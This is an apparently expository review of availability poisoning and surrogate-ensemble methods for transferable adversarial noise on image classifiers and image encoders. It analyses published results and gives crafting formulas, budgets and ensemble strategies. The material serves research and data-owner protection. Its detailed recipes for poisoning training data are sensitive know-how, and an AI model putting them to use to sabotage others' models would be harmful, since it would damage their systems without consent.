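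Nearly all of the effect comes from the first goal. When Liu and colleagues used that goal alone, the ResNet-18 scored 13.12%, but when they used only the goal of making the image uninformative, it scored 90.71%. They also added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images, and the victim predicted the label that went with the noise 96.36% of the time, so it had clearly learned to identify the class from the noise. They name error-minimising and synthetic noise among the methods with similar results, but not adversarial poisoning.

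The method is closer to error-maximising noise than its description suggests. The owner subtracts a pattern that the linear classifier associates with the true class, which lowers that classifier's score for the true class and raises its loss. The calculation with 101 coordinates did the same to a linear surrogate. The main difference is that on real images the victims' accuracy usually ends up near chance rather than below it.

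Liu and colleagues propose that unlearnable data work in general by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. They measure linearity by how much accuracy a network loses to a one-step evasion attack, which works best when the network responds nearly linearly to small changes in its input. They compared networks trained on a half-poisoned training set with networks trained on only the clean half. All eight kinds of noise made the network more vulnerable. At an attack size of 1/255, the extra loss of accuracy was 16.4 percentage points for Liu and colleagues' own noise and 25.4 for adversarial poisoning, the largest of the eight.

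This only weakly supports the general claim. A network that relies more on non-robust features would also be easier to fool with a small change, whether or not it had become more linear. The networks in this test also still scored about 90% on clean images, because half of their training data was clean, so the measurement provides little evidence about a victim that has failed.

### Useful features survive in the victim

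The mislabelled-feature account implies that a poisoned model has learned useful features of the classes but attached them to the wrong labels. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn a picture into a list of feature values (512 in a ResNet-18), and the last layer combines those values linearly into a score for each class. To test the account, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze the earlier layers of the poisoned model and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

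After class-targeted adversarial poisoning, the repaired ResNet-18 reached 69.99% on clean test images. The same procedure on a network with random, untrained features reached 35.97%, so the poisoned training had added about 34 points. The features improved throughout training, even while the victim's own accuracy fell below 10%. The gains were similar for a vision transformer (37.40% with random features, 68.97% with poisoned ones) and a VGG-16 (35.69% and 64.73%).

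The 101-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose the earlier layers pass on two features, the strong coordinate and the sum of the hundred weak ones. The victim gives them weights of 0.7 and −0.2. Refitting those two weights on clean data changes them to 1 and 0.1, and accuracy returns to 92%, even though the features are unchanged.

Retraining the last layer recovered much less accuracy after other kinds of noise. It gave 39.56% after error-minimising noise and 43.31% after synthetic separable noise, not far above random features. With one random pattern per class it gave 66.79%, but only with weights saved early in training. The useful features then weakened as the victim came to rely on the patterns, which have no counterpart in clean images. Adversarial noise is different because it consists of features that networks also use on clean images.

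This is bad news for an owner who cares about privacy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues stress that low test accuracy does not show that a model has learned nothing from the protected pictures. But the attack is less practical than the 69.99% might suggest. Fowl and colleagues trained a network from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, with no poisoned images, and it scored 82.30%. Someone who has those 5,000 clean images would do better to train on them directly.

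### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Noise can also fool a surrogate without containing anything that another network could learn. Nakkiran built such noise deliberately. He trained one ResNet-18, f, as the target of the attack, and ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random weights. For an image x with true label y and target label t, he then minimised

L(f(x + δ), t) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x + δ), y).

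The first term makes f predict t. The second keeps the other ten networks' predictions correct, so it penalises any pattern that would also make them predict t. The patterns that remain should be specific to f.

Both this non-transferring noise and ordinary PGD noise, with ten steps at 8/255, fooled f more than 98% of the time. On a freshly trained ResNet-18, the PGD noise produced the target answer 52.1% of the time and the non-transferring noise only 0.8%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each perturbed image the next label in the list. A new network trained on the PGD images classified 23.7% of clean test images correctly and gave the next label to 40.4%. A network trained on the images with non-transferring noise classified 2.5% correctly and gave the next label to 75.9%, having learned to match the visible content, rather than the noise, with the shifted labels.

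By his argument about renaming labels, these figures also predict how well each kind of noise would work as a poison. With the correct labels restored, a victim trained on the non-transferring noise should classify about 75.9% of clean images correctly, and one trained on the PGD noise about 40.4%. The non-transferring noise would be a much weaker poison, even though both kinds fool the surrogate almost every time. Success against the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to a poison's strength unless the noise also affects other networks.

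The result also helps answer the objection about copied boundaries. In the non-transferring set, nearly every label agreed with f's own answer, so a network that needed only labels consistent with f should have learned from it, but it did not. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the finding and replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They think it strengthens the link between transfer and learnable features, since networks also fail to learn from noise that does not transfer.

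Nakkiran showed in a second example that such quirks can come from overfitting. He trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong, until the network fitted 99.9% of the training set. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image, although a simple linear rule for the same task withstands changes of up to 0.9. When he stopped training after one pass over the data, the network was robust.

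Researchers still dispute the idea of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran considers the formal definition empty, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits some artificial features, but argue that networks could not have learned from the relabelled images if all the features were artificial. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are useful more broadly, in which case a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories and calls examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

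Noise computed on one surrogate can mix features that other networks share with quirks specific to that surrogate, and only the shared features are likely to mislead an unseen model. Nakkiran used ten extra networks to remove the shared features, but a poisoner can use extra networks to favor them, by making noise that fools all the networks at once.

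## Combining several surrogates, and how much it helps

Evasion attackers often compute noise on several networks together (an ensemble). *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) was an early paper to use ensembles for poisons meant to transfer. Its targeted attack aimed to change the victim model's prediction on one chosen test image, and it left the model's general accuracy almost unchanged.

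### Eighteen networks and one frog

The chosen image was a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog, which the attacker wanted the victim model to classify as a ship. The victim was an existing network fine-tuned, or trained further, on a small set of 500 images. The attacker supplied five of them, all correctly labelled photographs of ships with added noise of up to 0.1 of the brightness range, about three times the usual 8/255.

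An older method, feature collision, alters a ship until the surrogate's features for it match those for the frog. The match seldom holds on another network, which has different features. Zhu and colleagues instead alter five ships so that their features surround the frog's. If the frog's features are a weighted average of the five ships' features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, then any linear classifier that labels all five "ship" must also label the frog "ship". This is because the classifier's lead for "ship" over another class is a linear function of the features, so its value at the frog is a weighted average of five positive numbers and is also positive.

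The attack tries to arrange this on every surrogate at once. With φᵢ for the features in surrogate i, t for the frog and xⱼ for the altered ships, it solves

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖².

The weights cᵢⱼ can differ from one surrogate to the next, so the frog's features may lie anywhere inside the shape that the ships' features form, called a convex polytope. Dividing by the size of the frog's features stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum.

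Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates, with six architectures each trained at three rates of dropout. Dropout switches off neurons at random, and they left it on while crafting the poison, so each step used slightly different versions of the 18 networks. This enlarged the ensemble without taking more memory.

The experiment used 50 frog images as targets, one at a time. When the victim retrained only its last layer, the attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight victim architectures. Two of the eight were not in the surrogate ensemble. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time. Both methods used the same 18 surrogates, so the comparison measures the benefit of surrounding the frog in feature space, not the benefit of using many networks.

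Transfer was harder when the victim retrained the whole network. With 12 surrogates, the basic attack almost never worked, and it failed every time against a ResNet-50 even though the ensemble contained ResNet-50s. Surrounding the frog in the feature spaces of several layers raised the success rate above 60% for architectures in the ensemble. The attack still had little success against GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates' designs.

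The original attack was also slow. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reports that it took 1,002 minutes (about 17 hours) on a graphics processor to make five poison images for one frog, and that about 15 of those hours were spent finding the weights cᵢⱼ. Fixing every weight at 1/5 cut the total to 47 minutes and generally raised the success rate, with all 18 networks still in use. Using 18 networks is therefore practical for five images, but someone protecting the whole CIFAR-10 training set would have to perturb 50,000.

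### What to average

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A poisoner with K surrogates can average the probabilities, the logits or the losses, or add the pixel gradients. Adding gradients has the same effect as averaging losses, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients and the sign step removes the overall scale.

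Methods of combining surrogates differ in how much weight they give each network. Suppose there are two classes and two surrogates: A, which the noise has not yet fooled, gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and B, which it has fooled, gives 0.01. The combined gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of each network's margin, which is the logit of the true class minus that of the other. Differentiating −log p with respect to the margin gives a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. The weight is therefore 0.1 for A and 0.99 for B. The weights for the other methods can be derived in the same way.

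| Quantity averaged | Relative weight of each network | Share of the weight on A, not yet fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on the true class, which the poisoner raises | 1 − p | 9% |
| Losses on the wrong class, which the poisoner lowers | p | 99% |
| Probabilities | p(1 − p) | 90% |
| Logits | equal | 50% |

When untargeted losses are averaged, most of the gradient therefore comes from a network that has already failed. Class-targeted noise avoids this because the loss on the wrong class is largest for networks that the noise does not yet fool. These shares are only a rough guide, since the margin gradients also differ in size between real networks.

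*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), a paper on evasion, proposes averaging the networks' logits, optionally with a weight for each network. It argues that logits preserve fine differences in the networks' outputs because they carry the log ratios between class probabilities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, also chose logits for their simplicity and effectiveness.

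### The price of more networks

The averaging itself takes almost no compute, but each step requires computing a gradient through every network. In evasion tests by Yang and colleagues, 20 surrogates therefore took five times as much time and memory as four. The researchers perturbed 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten steps, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on eight other models. An attack with momentum fooled those models 72.6% of the time on average with four surrogates and 93.2% with 20. The gains levelled off as the ensemble grew.

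They also drew four of the 20 networks at random for each step. Success rose to 88.4%, which closed three-quarters of the gap between four fixed networks and all 20, with only as much computation as four networks need. Over ten steps, such draws use about 18 of the 20 networks at least once. The benefit was smaller for stronger attacks. One of these also looks for noise whose effect changes little under further small shifts. Its success rate was 92.9% with four fixed networks, 95.9% with random draws and 97.6% with all 20.

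The choice of surrogates also matters. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) advises evasion attackers with few surrogates to mix ordinary and adversarially trained networks before mixing architectures. In its tests, removing one kind of surrogate had little effect on success against targets of the other kind. This advice may not suit poisoning, because Fowl and colleagues found that poison crafted on a robust surrogate was weak.

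The owner of a private collection must also usually train surrogates on it, whereas many evasion attackers can download trained ImageNet networks for free. Using thirty surrogates then requires thirty training runs before the owner can perturb any pictures.

### One training run as an ensemble

In *Self-Ensemble Protection*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) get several surrogates from one network by saving copies of its weights, called checkpoints, at successive stages of training. This takes less computation than training several networks. They argue that the noise should exploit weaknesses in the whole training process, because the owner knows neither the victim's architecture nor its training routine. They therefore look for perturbed images that the surrogate would misclassify at every stage, reasoning that a network that learns from such images will tend to ignore normal ones.

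For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 on clean images for 120 epochs and saved 30 checkpoints, one every four epochs. Each class had a fixed wrong class five places down the list, so dogs received aeroplane noise and aeroplanes received dog noise. They then updated the noise on each image 30 times:

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(Σₖ gₖ), −ε, ε).

Here gₖ is the pixel gradient of L(fₖ(x + δ), h(y)), where fₖ is the k-th checkpoint and h(y) is the wrong class. The sign is negative because the noise lowers the loss on that class. Each update needs one gradient from every checkpoint, so each image needs 900 gradients.

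Chen and colleagues compared the pixel gradients of checkpoints from one network on 1,000 images, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 or −1 for parallel gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. Gradients from checkpoints 24 epochs apart were nearly perpendicular, as were those from five different architectures. This suggests that checkpoints of one network vary enough to be useful together, but the evidence is only modest, because a low cosine shows that two gradients have little in common, not that both help to fool a new network. Even two random directions among 3,072 colour values have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.014.

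The full method has two additions. One, feature alignment, replaces the classification loss with a distance between features:

minimise over δ: Σₖ ‖φₖ(x + δ) − cₖ(h(y))‖².

Here φₖ gives the feature values just before the last layer of checkpoint k, and cₖ(h(y)) is their average over the clean training images of the wrong class. If the wrong class for dogs is aeroplane, the noise moves a dog picture's features towards the aeroplane average in each checkpoint. The idea comes from neural collapse, in which each class's features tend to cluster tightly around their average late in training, so it fits the later checkpoints better than the early ones.

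In the workshop paper by Fowl and colleagues, noise that only inflated a surrogate's features was a weak poison. Feature alignment differs because it pushes every image of a class toward the same specific target, as class-targeted noise does.

The other addition, variance reduction, deals with disagreement among the checkpoints. At the current image x, the method computes every checkpoint's gradient gₖ(x) and their average ḡ(x). It then makes 15 trial moves on a copy of the image, x̂. For each, it picks one checkpoint at random and updates a running total v:

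v ← v + gₖ(x̂) − (gₖ(x) − ḡ(x)).

The term in brackets is how much that checkpoint differed from the average at the starting point, and subtracting it removes much of the checkpoint's individual bias. Before the copy has moved, the quantity added to v is exactly ḡ(x). Later trial moves add information about how the gradients change nearby. After all 15 trial moves, the attack moves the real image one step against the sign of v, to bring its features closer to the wrong class's average, and the process repeats.

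### Results at a quarter of the usual budget

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method at 2/255, where single-surrogate noise lowers accuracy much less than at 8/255. They trained five victim architectures, all of which score about 95% on clean CIFAR-10 images after normal training. The last three columns give clean test accuracy in per cent.

| Surrogates | Epochs of surrogate training | Gradients per image | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Mean of five victims |
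|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 40 | 1,000 | 41.35 | 52.22 | 45.1 |
| 30 separately trained networks | 3,600 | 900 | 16.32 | 29.19 | 19.9 |
| 30 checkpoints | 120 | 900 | 19.92 | 28.12 | 21.3 |
| 30 checkpoints with feature alignment | 120 | 900 | 16.91 | 26.82 | 19.8 |
| 15 checkpoints with both additions | 120 | 900 | 14.68 | 23.66 | 17.5 |

Moving from one surrogate to 30 checkpoints more than halved the victims' accuracy. Feature alignment and variance reduction together lowered it by only about four more percentage points. The single-surrogate baseline was already competitive with earlier work. It cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 41.35%, close to the 40.14% that Fowl and colleagues reported with twice the noise budget.

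The method trained only one network to reach these figures. Separately trained networks gave only slightly stronger poison than plain checkpoints and took 30 times as much training. Chen and colleagues report one accuracy per victim in this comparison and no range over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two between the ensemble methods may not be reliable.

### What the comparison held equal

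Chen and colleagues describe the single-surrogate and checkpoint methods as using equal computation. Their totals for surrogate training and noise crafting were roughly equal. If one epoch counts as one gradient per image, the single surrogate used 1,040 gradients per image and the checkpoints used 1,020. The 30 separate networks exceeded this budget, using 4,500, although crafting their noise took 900 gradients per image, the same as for the checkpoints.

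The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using many checkpoints from that of longer training. The single surrogate was trained for only 40 epochs, while the network that supplied the checkpoints was trained for 120, and the comparison doesn't include a single ResNet-18 trained for the full 120. The single surrogate's 1,000 gradients also came from four separate runs of 250 steps, and a fresh run is unlikely to add much when 250 steps already solve the problem well.

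In another experiment, they used 3, 5, 10, 30 or 120 checkpoints from the same 120-epoch run and left the other settings alone. More checkpoints generally produced stronger poison, even though the length of training stayed the same. The improvement shrank as the number grew, and going from 30 to 120 did not reliably help. With 120, the owner would use the weights from every epoch and compute four times as many gradients for each update as with 30.

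The 30 separate networks had a different advantage. They appear to have included six networks of each victim's architecture, so the victims would have been new to the ensemble only in their random weights. The ensemble consisted of five architectures, each trained from six random starts. In their comparison of gradients, Chen and colleagues name these architectures as ResNet-18, SENet-18, VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, which are also the five victims. The method's published code (Chen, *SEP*) also gives a single list for both roles.

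This makes the 19.9% a poor measure of how well a mixed ensemble works against an unfamiliar architecture. A fairer test would leave each victim's architecture out of the ensemble in turn. The test was harder for the checkpoints, because all were ResNet-18s and four of the five victims had other architectures. They still came within 1.4 points of the mixed ensemble on average, and did about a point better against VGG-16, even though the mixed ensemble apparently included six VGG-16s.

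The full method's lead over the 30 networks is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues applied feature alignment and variance reduction to the checkpoints but not to the separately trained ensemble. Both techniques work with any set of surrogates, so a mixed ensemble might have gained from them too.

Images perturbed with ResNet-18 checkpoints were mostly misclassified by a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-16 throughout those networks' training, while images with autoregressive noise were classified much like clean ones. This supports the claim that the errors carry over from one training run to another. It does not show that such errors are necessary for poisoning, because autoregressive noise does severe damage without them.

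### Less to gain at 8/255

At the usual budget of 8/255, using several surrogates instead of one helps the owner only a little in absolute terms. Chen and colleagues report that a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.25% to 4.73%, a drop of 1.5 points, compared with 26.7 points at 2/255. A DenseNet-121's accuracy fell from 6.22% to 3.76%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 3.49% to 2.65%.

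A single surrogate already makes the victim useless at this budget, which leaves little accuracy to remove. The typical gain may be somewhat larger than 1.5 points, since the 6.25% was one of the better single-surrogate results.

The stronger argument for an ensemble is that it lets the owner use less noise. With both additions, noise of 2/255 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.68%, far below its accuracy with one surrogate at 4/255. The smaller budget also kept most victim models below 30% on CIFAR-100 and on a subset of ImageNet, though a VGG-16 still reached 66.73% on CIFAR-100. These results are for ordinary training. Adversarial training restored a ResNet-18's accuracy to about 82% even at 8/255.

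### Protecting only some classes

Chen and colleagues set up their ImageNet test differently, training both surrogate and victim on 100 classes but perturbing the pictures in only ten. They measured accuracy on clean test pictures from those ten classes. At 8/255, a ResNet-18 scored 0% with noise from several surrogates, compared with 2.30% with noise from one. A VGG-16 scored 0.60%, compared with 5.40%. At 2/255, the ResNet-18 scored 8.80% with noise from several surrogates.

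They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 to see what mistakes the victim network would make. The first five classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) stayed clean, and the other five carried noise with features of those clean classes. The network did well on the first five classes, but it assigned every clean test picture of a dog, frog, horse, ship or lorry to one of them. In a more extreme version, only aeroplanes stayed clean, and the other nine classes carried noise with aeroplane features. The network labelled every test picture "aeroplane".

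Chen and colleagues conclude that, to the network, clean pictures of different classes resemble each other more than they resemble protected pictures. The mislabelled-feature account alone does not easily explain this. If aeroplane features had simply come to mean "dog", the network should have mistaken clean aeroplanes for dogs, but it had also trained on correctly labelled clean aeroplanes. It probably learned to treat the noise as a sign of the protected classes, and so ruled those classes out when a test picture had no noise. That would be a shortcut, even though it came from adversarial features.

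When Chen and colleagues perturbed all ten classes at 8/255, the errors looked more like those Fowl and colleagues had found. The network tended to confuse each class with its partner five places away. It also favored one class, though which class it favored could change during training.

As in the earlier tests on faces, every training image of the protected classes was perturbed. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) points out that existing availability attacks usually work only when all the training data is perturbed. Here the owner also needed clean images of the other 90 ImageNet classes to train the surrogate.

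### Image encoders as surrogates

Several surrogates may also help to protect the output of image generators. In *RAPID*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a company that sells access to a text-to-image model. A competitor can submit many prompts and train a copy of the model on the resulting pictures, a practice known as distillation. The company wants to return pictures that customers can use but that make poor training material.

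Many such generators work on compressed pictures. An encoder turns each picture into a smaller array of numbers, and a decoder turns the array back into a picture. Wang and colleagues retrain the company's decoder so that every picture it produces contains the protective changes. They pass the protected picture and its clean version through a surrogate encoder and train the company's decoder to increase the difference between the two resulting arrays. They also increase the colour difference when the surrogate's decoder reconstructs the protected picture, and penalise visible changes in the picture the customer receives.

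The company has the same difficulty as the owner of CIFAR-10, because it doesn't know which encoder the competitor will use. There are no class labels here, so the noise is not error-maximising in the sense used for classifiers. Protection made with one surrogate lowered an automatic quality score for the competitor's images from 3.10 to 1.59 on pictures of animal faces. Wang and colleagues found that such protection had only limited effect when the competitor's encoder belonged to a distant family.

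They then retrained the decoder against several surrogate encoders at once. FLUX2klein and SSD, two competing models trained on the resulting pictures, produced visibly worse images than copies trained on clean output. FLUX2klein's images had distorted structure and false background colours, and SSD's were severely distorted.

The only evidence for this extension is a set of sample images from one collection. Wang and colleagues give no quality scores for the ensemble and do not show single-surrogate results beside it, so the size of the gain is unknown. They describe the ensemble only as several fixed encoders and do not say whether it included those used by the two competing models. They argue that a few surrogates could cover much of the market because many image generators share a small number of encoder families. The method does not directly apply to generators that work on pixels, which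 have no such encoder.

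## Why averaging over surrogates improves transfer

Averaging over several surrogates helps noise transfer because it reduces the influence of each network's quirks and keeps the patterns that many networks respond to. Most of the evidence comes from evasion attacks, where the target is already trained.

### Overfitting to one surrogate

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested many evasion attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 16/255. One large gradient step computed on a ResNet-50 fooled that network on 49.2% of the pictures and an Inception-v3, a different convolutional network, on 32.8%. Ten smaller steps fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% but the Inception-v3 on only 17.7%. Against a vision transformer, success fell from 11.9% to 7.5%. The extra steps overfitted the noise to the ResNet-50, which made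 it less effective on the other networks, much as a model can overfit its training data.

Using several surrogates reduces this overfitting. A momentum attack computed on the ResNet-50 alone fooled four vision transformers 22.8% of the time on average. When Wang and colleagues averaged the outputs of four convolutional networks instead, the same attack fooled the transformers 54.4% of the time.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) gives the usual explanation that averaging tends to keep the parts of the gradient that are stable across networks and suppress the parts specific to one. It explains the benefit of random changes to the image in the same way, since one network applied to several altered copies acts as a kind of ensemble. Such changes do not always help, since they made little difference to the poison in Fowl and colleagues' workshop paper.

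### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues worked out how well a small perturbation made on a surrogate should work on a fixed target. Let g be the target's pixel gradient and ĝ the surrogate's. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by about δ · g. If the budget limits the overall length of δ to ε, an attacker who knows the target moves along g and raises the loss by ε|g|. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves along ĝ instead and raises it by

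ε|g| × (ĝ · g) / (|ĝ||g|).

An attack crafted on a surrogate achieves a fraction of the loss increase that a direct attack on the target model would achieve. This fraction is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's gradients, called gradient alignment. At an alignment of 0.04, the surrogate-based attack achieves 4% of the direct attack's increase.

If each pixel's change is capped at ε, the noise becomes ε · sign(ĝ), which raises the target's loss by ε Σⱼ sign(ĝⱼ)gⱼ, out of a possible ε Σⱼ|gⱼ|. Transfer then depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, with each pixel weighted by |gⱼ|. This formula and the previous one both describe a single small step. An attack with many steps recomputes the gradient each time, so its total effect can be much larger than the initial gradient alignment suggests.

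Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. They divided each target's error under a surrogate-based attack by its error under a direct attack. The correlation between this ratio and the alignment was 0.91 for these classifiers and 0.69 for classifiers that detect malicious Android apps.

They also found that simpler surrogates usually gave better evasion attacks. They varied regularisation, a penalty during training that favours smoother functions. At a medium attack size, noise from a weakly regularised linear support vector machine caused an average error of 22% in the target classifiers, compared with 69% for noise from a strongly regularised one. The smoother model's loss also varied less when they trained it on different samples of the data. They suggest that one strongly regularised surrogate can have a similar effect to an ensemble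 with less computation.

### A toy model of averaging

A calculation illustrates how averaging raises alignment. Suppose every model's gradient on an image has length 1, and any two models' gradients have cosine similarity ρ, whether both models are surrogates or one is the unseen model.

The average of n surrogates' gradients has squared length ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. The shared part contributes ρ regardless of how many surrogates there are, while the individual parts increasingly cancel out. The dot product of the average with the unseen model's gradient is still ρ. Dividing by the length gives

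alignment = ρ / √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ).

| Cosine between any two models | 1 surrogate | 5 surrogates | 30 surrogates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

With ρ = 0.04, using five surrogates instead of one doubles the alignment, and using thirty nearly quadruples it. The limit is √ρ, because averaging removes what the surrogates do not share but cannot create agreement with the unseen model. The attack reaches half of this limit with eight surrogates, and each additional surrogate adds less.

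Real surrogates may resemble each other more than they resemble the victim. If their gradients have cosine a with each other and b with the victim's, the formula becomes

alignment = b / √( a + (1 − a)/n ).

If b is again 0.04 but the surrogates are close relatives with a = 0.36, thirty of them give an alignment of only 0.065, compared with 0.15 when a is 0.04. More varied surrogates help here because they repeat less of each other's individual noise. This assumes b stays the same. If the more varied surrogates also have less in common with the victim, b falls and the benefit can disappear, and at b = 0 no number of surrogates helps.

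Defenders use the same principle when several networks vote on an answer, because an attacker then needs noise that fools most of them. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes a defence that trains the networks to have dissimilar loss gradients, so that attacks transfer less well between them.

Yang and colleagues found average gradient cosines of only about 0.006 in ensembles of three and four ImageNet networks. In the toy model, a cosine of 0.006 gives an alignment of 0.025 with 20 surrogates, about four times the alignment with one. An ensemble of Chen and colleagues' checkpoints could therefore still be useful even though their gradients are nearly perpendicular, provided the small shared part is real and the victim has it too.

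### Transferability error

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give a more general account. They treat the unknown target as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. For an adversarial image x′ made from x, they define

transferability error = max over x″ of E[ L(f(x″; θ), y) ] − E[ L(f(x′; θ), y) ].

Here E averages over the possible weights θ, and x″ ranges over every image within the perturbation budget. The error is zero when no other allowed image would give these models a higher average loss.

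The attacker cannot compute this average, so they use the average over n surrogates instead. Yao and colleagues prove that the transferability error is at most twice the largest gap between the two averages. Noise computed on a sample of networks has to work on new networks, just as in ordinary machine learning a network trained on a sample of pictures has to work on new ones.

They then split the average loss into two parts. For models that output one number f, and for squared error, the split is

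E[ (f − y)² ] = (f̄ − y)² + Var(f),

where f̄ is the models' average output. They call (f̄ − y)² vulnerability and Var(f) diversity. Raising either one lowers the transferability error if the other stays the same.

Suppose the true label is 1 and three models output −0.2, −0.6 and −1.0 on an adversarial image. Their squared errors are 1.44, 2.56 and 4.00, which average 2.67. The mean output is −0.6, so vulnerability is (−1.6)² = 2.56. The outputs differ from their mean by 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so diversity is 0.32/3, or about 0.11. Vulnerability and diversity add up to the average loss of 2.67, and vulnerability accounts for nearly all of it.

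Diversity here means disagreement on the attacked image, not a low cosine between gradients. Greater diversity can also raise the average loss without fooling more models. If the outputs were 0.4, −0.6 and −1.6, the mean would still be −0.6, but diversity would rise to 0.67 and the average loss to 3.23. One of the three models would now classify the image correctly, because its output is positive. The split is exact for squared error, but it does not show that an attacker should seek disagreement for its own sake.

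Yao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on transferability error that has two terms. The first measures how flexibly the surrogates' losses can vary. For plain multilayer networks, it grows with the size of the weights and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of surrogates. The second also shrinks as 1/√n, but it grows with the statistical dependence between the surrogates' weights. Using four times as many surrogates would therefore halve the bound if nothing else changed. The bound is also tighter when the surrogates are less dependent on each other and, where the noise overfits, when the networks are simpler.

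Such a limit covers the worst case and may not predict how well a particular attack works. For example, Chen and colleagues found that 30 checkpoints from one training run made nearly as strong a poison as 30 separately trained networks, even though the checkpoints depend heavily on each other. The main theorem also assumes that the surrogates and the target share the same set of possible weights, although Yao and colleagues discuss an extension to different sets.

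### Fifty-four small networks

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, with one network for each combination of six designs, three kinds of image transformation during training and three strengths of regularisation. Three of the designs were convolutional and three were fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The target was a separately trained ResNet-18.

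They attacked with 20 momentum steps and recorded both parts of the loss. As the attack went on, its success and the average loss rose together, while diversity was about ten times smaller than the loss. In another experiment, they gradually enlarged the ensemble to up to 18 networks, and success against the ResNet-18 rose. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell as they added networks, but this hardly mattered because diversity was about 100 times smaller than vulnerability.

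The results support using more surrogates but provide less evidence about why this works. Yao and colleagues added the fully connected networks first and the convolutional ones later. Since the target was also convolutional, some of the later improvement may have come from adding surrogates that resembled the target.

Varied surrogates may still help even though diversity contributed little. They can lead the attack to noise that fools more networks, and this gain would show up as higher vulnerability. The experiment measured how much networks disagreed about the finished noise, not how much their differences had helped to produce it.

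### More surrogates, and which ones

*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that attack success against seven ImageNet models rose with the number of surrogates, following a regular empirical law. With only a few surrogates, success varied widely with the choice of networks. If one small ensemble outperforms another, the reason may therefore be a lucky choice of networks as much as a better method.

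Yang and colleagues enlarged their pool from 4 to 40 networks while using four at each step. The success rate rose steeply up to about 20 networks and more slowly after that. The toy model does not predict such an early slowdown, because with a cosine of 0.006 it would take about 55 surrogates to reach even half of the maximum alignment. A more likely reason is that success rates cannot exceed 100%, and with 20 surrogates few pictures remained to be fooled. The number 20 may therefore not carry over to poisoning, especially with a smaller noise budget.

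In a smaller test against four defended models, attacks using three fixed surrogates succeeded 30.8% of the time. Drawing three surrogates from a pool of four at each step raised this to 35.1%, almost the same as using all four at every step (35.2%). Over a whole attack, drawing from the pool averages the influence of all four networks, much as one large ensemble would.

To compare similar and varied surrogates, Yang and colleagues made ensembles of four networks from one family and an ensemble with one network from each of four families. These are the average success rates against eight targets:

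| Surrogates | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Four VGGs | 65.6 |
| Four dual path networks | 73.0 |
| Four ResNets | 73.3 |
| Four DenseNets | 76.5 |
| One from each family | 78.5 |

The mixed ensemble did best, but it beat the DenseNet ensemble by only two points, while the best and worst single-family ensembles were eleven points apart. Mixing families therefore helped less than choosing a good one. The VGG and DenseNet ensembles had an advantage because each apparently included one of the target networks. Without those two targets, the mixed ensemble still led the DenseNet ensemble by about two points.

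Optimising the choice of networks did not help. With two networks per step from a pool of 20, the attack succeeded 83.0% of the time with an optimised selection, 83.5% with random draws that could repeat a network at the next step, and 85.5% with random draws that used every network once before repeating any. For an owner with a pool of trained surrogates, using all of them in random order is simpler and may work better.

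### Smooth models and flat regions

Smoothness and diversity can conflict. Wang and Farnia, in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), found that evasion attacks transferred better from surrogates that performed similarly on training and test data. Stopping training early helped, as did limiting the surrogate's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast its output can change as the image changes.

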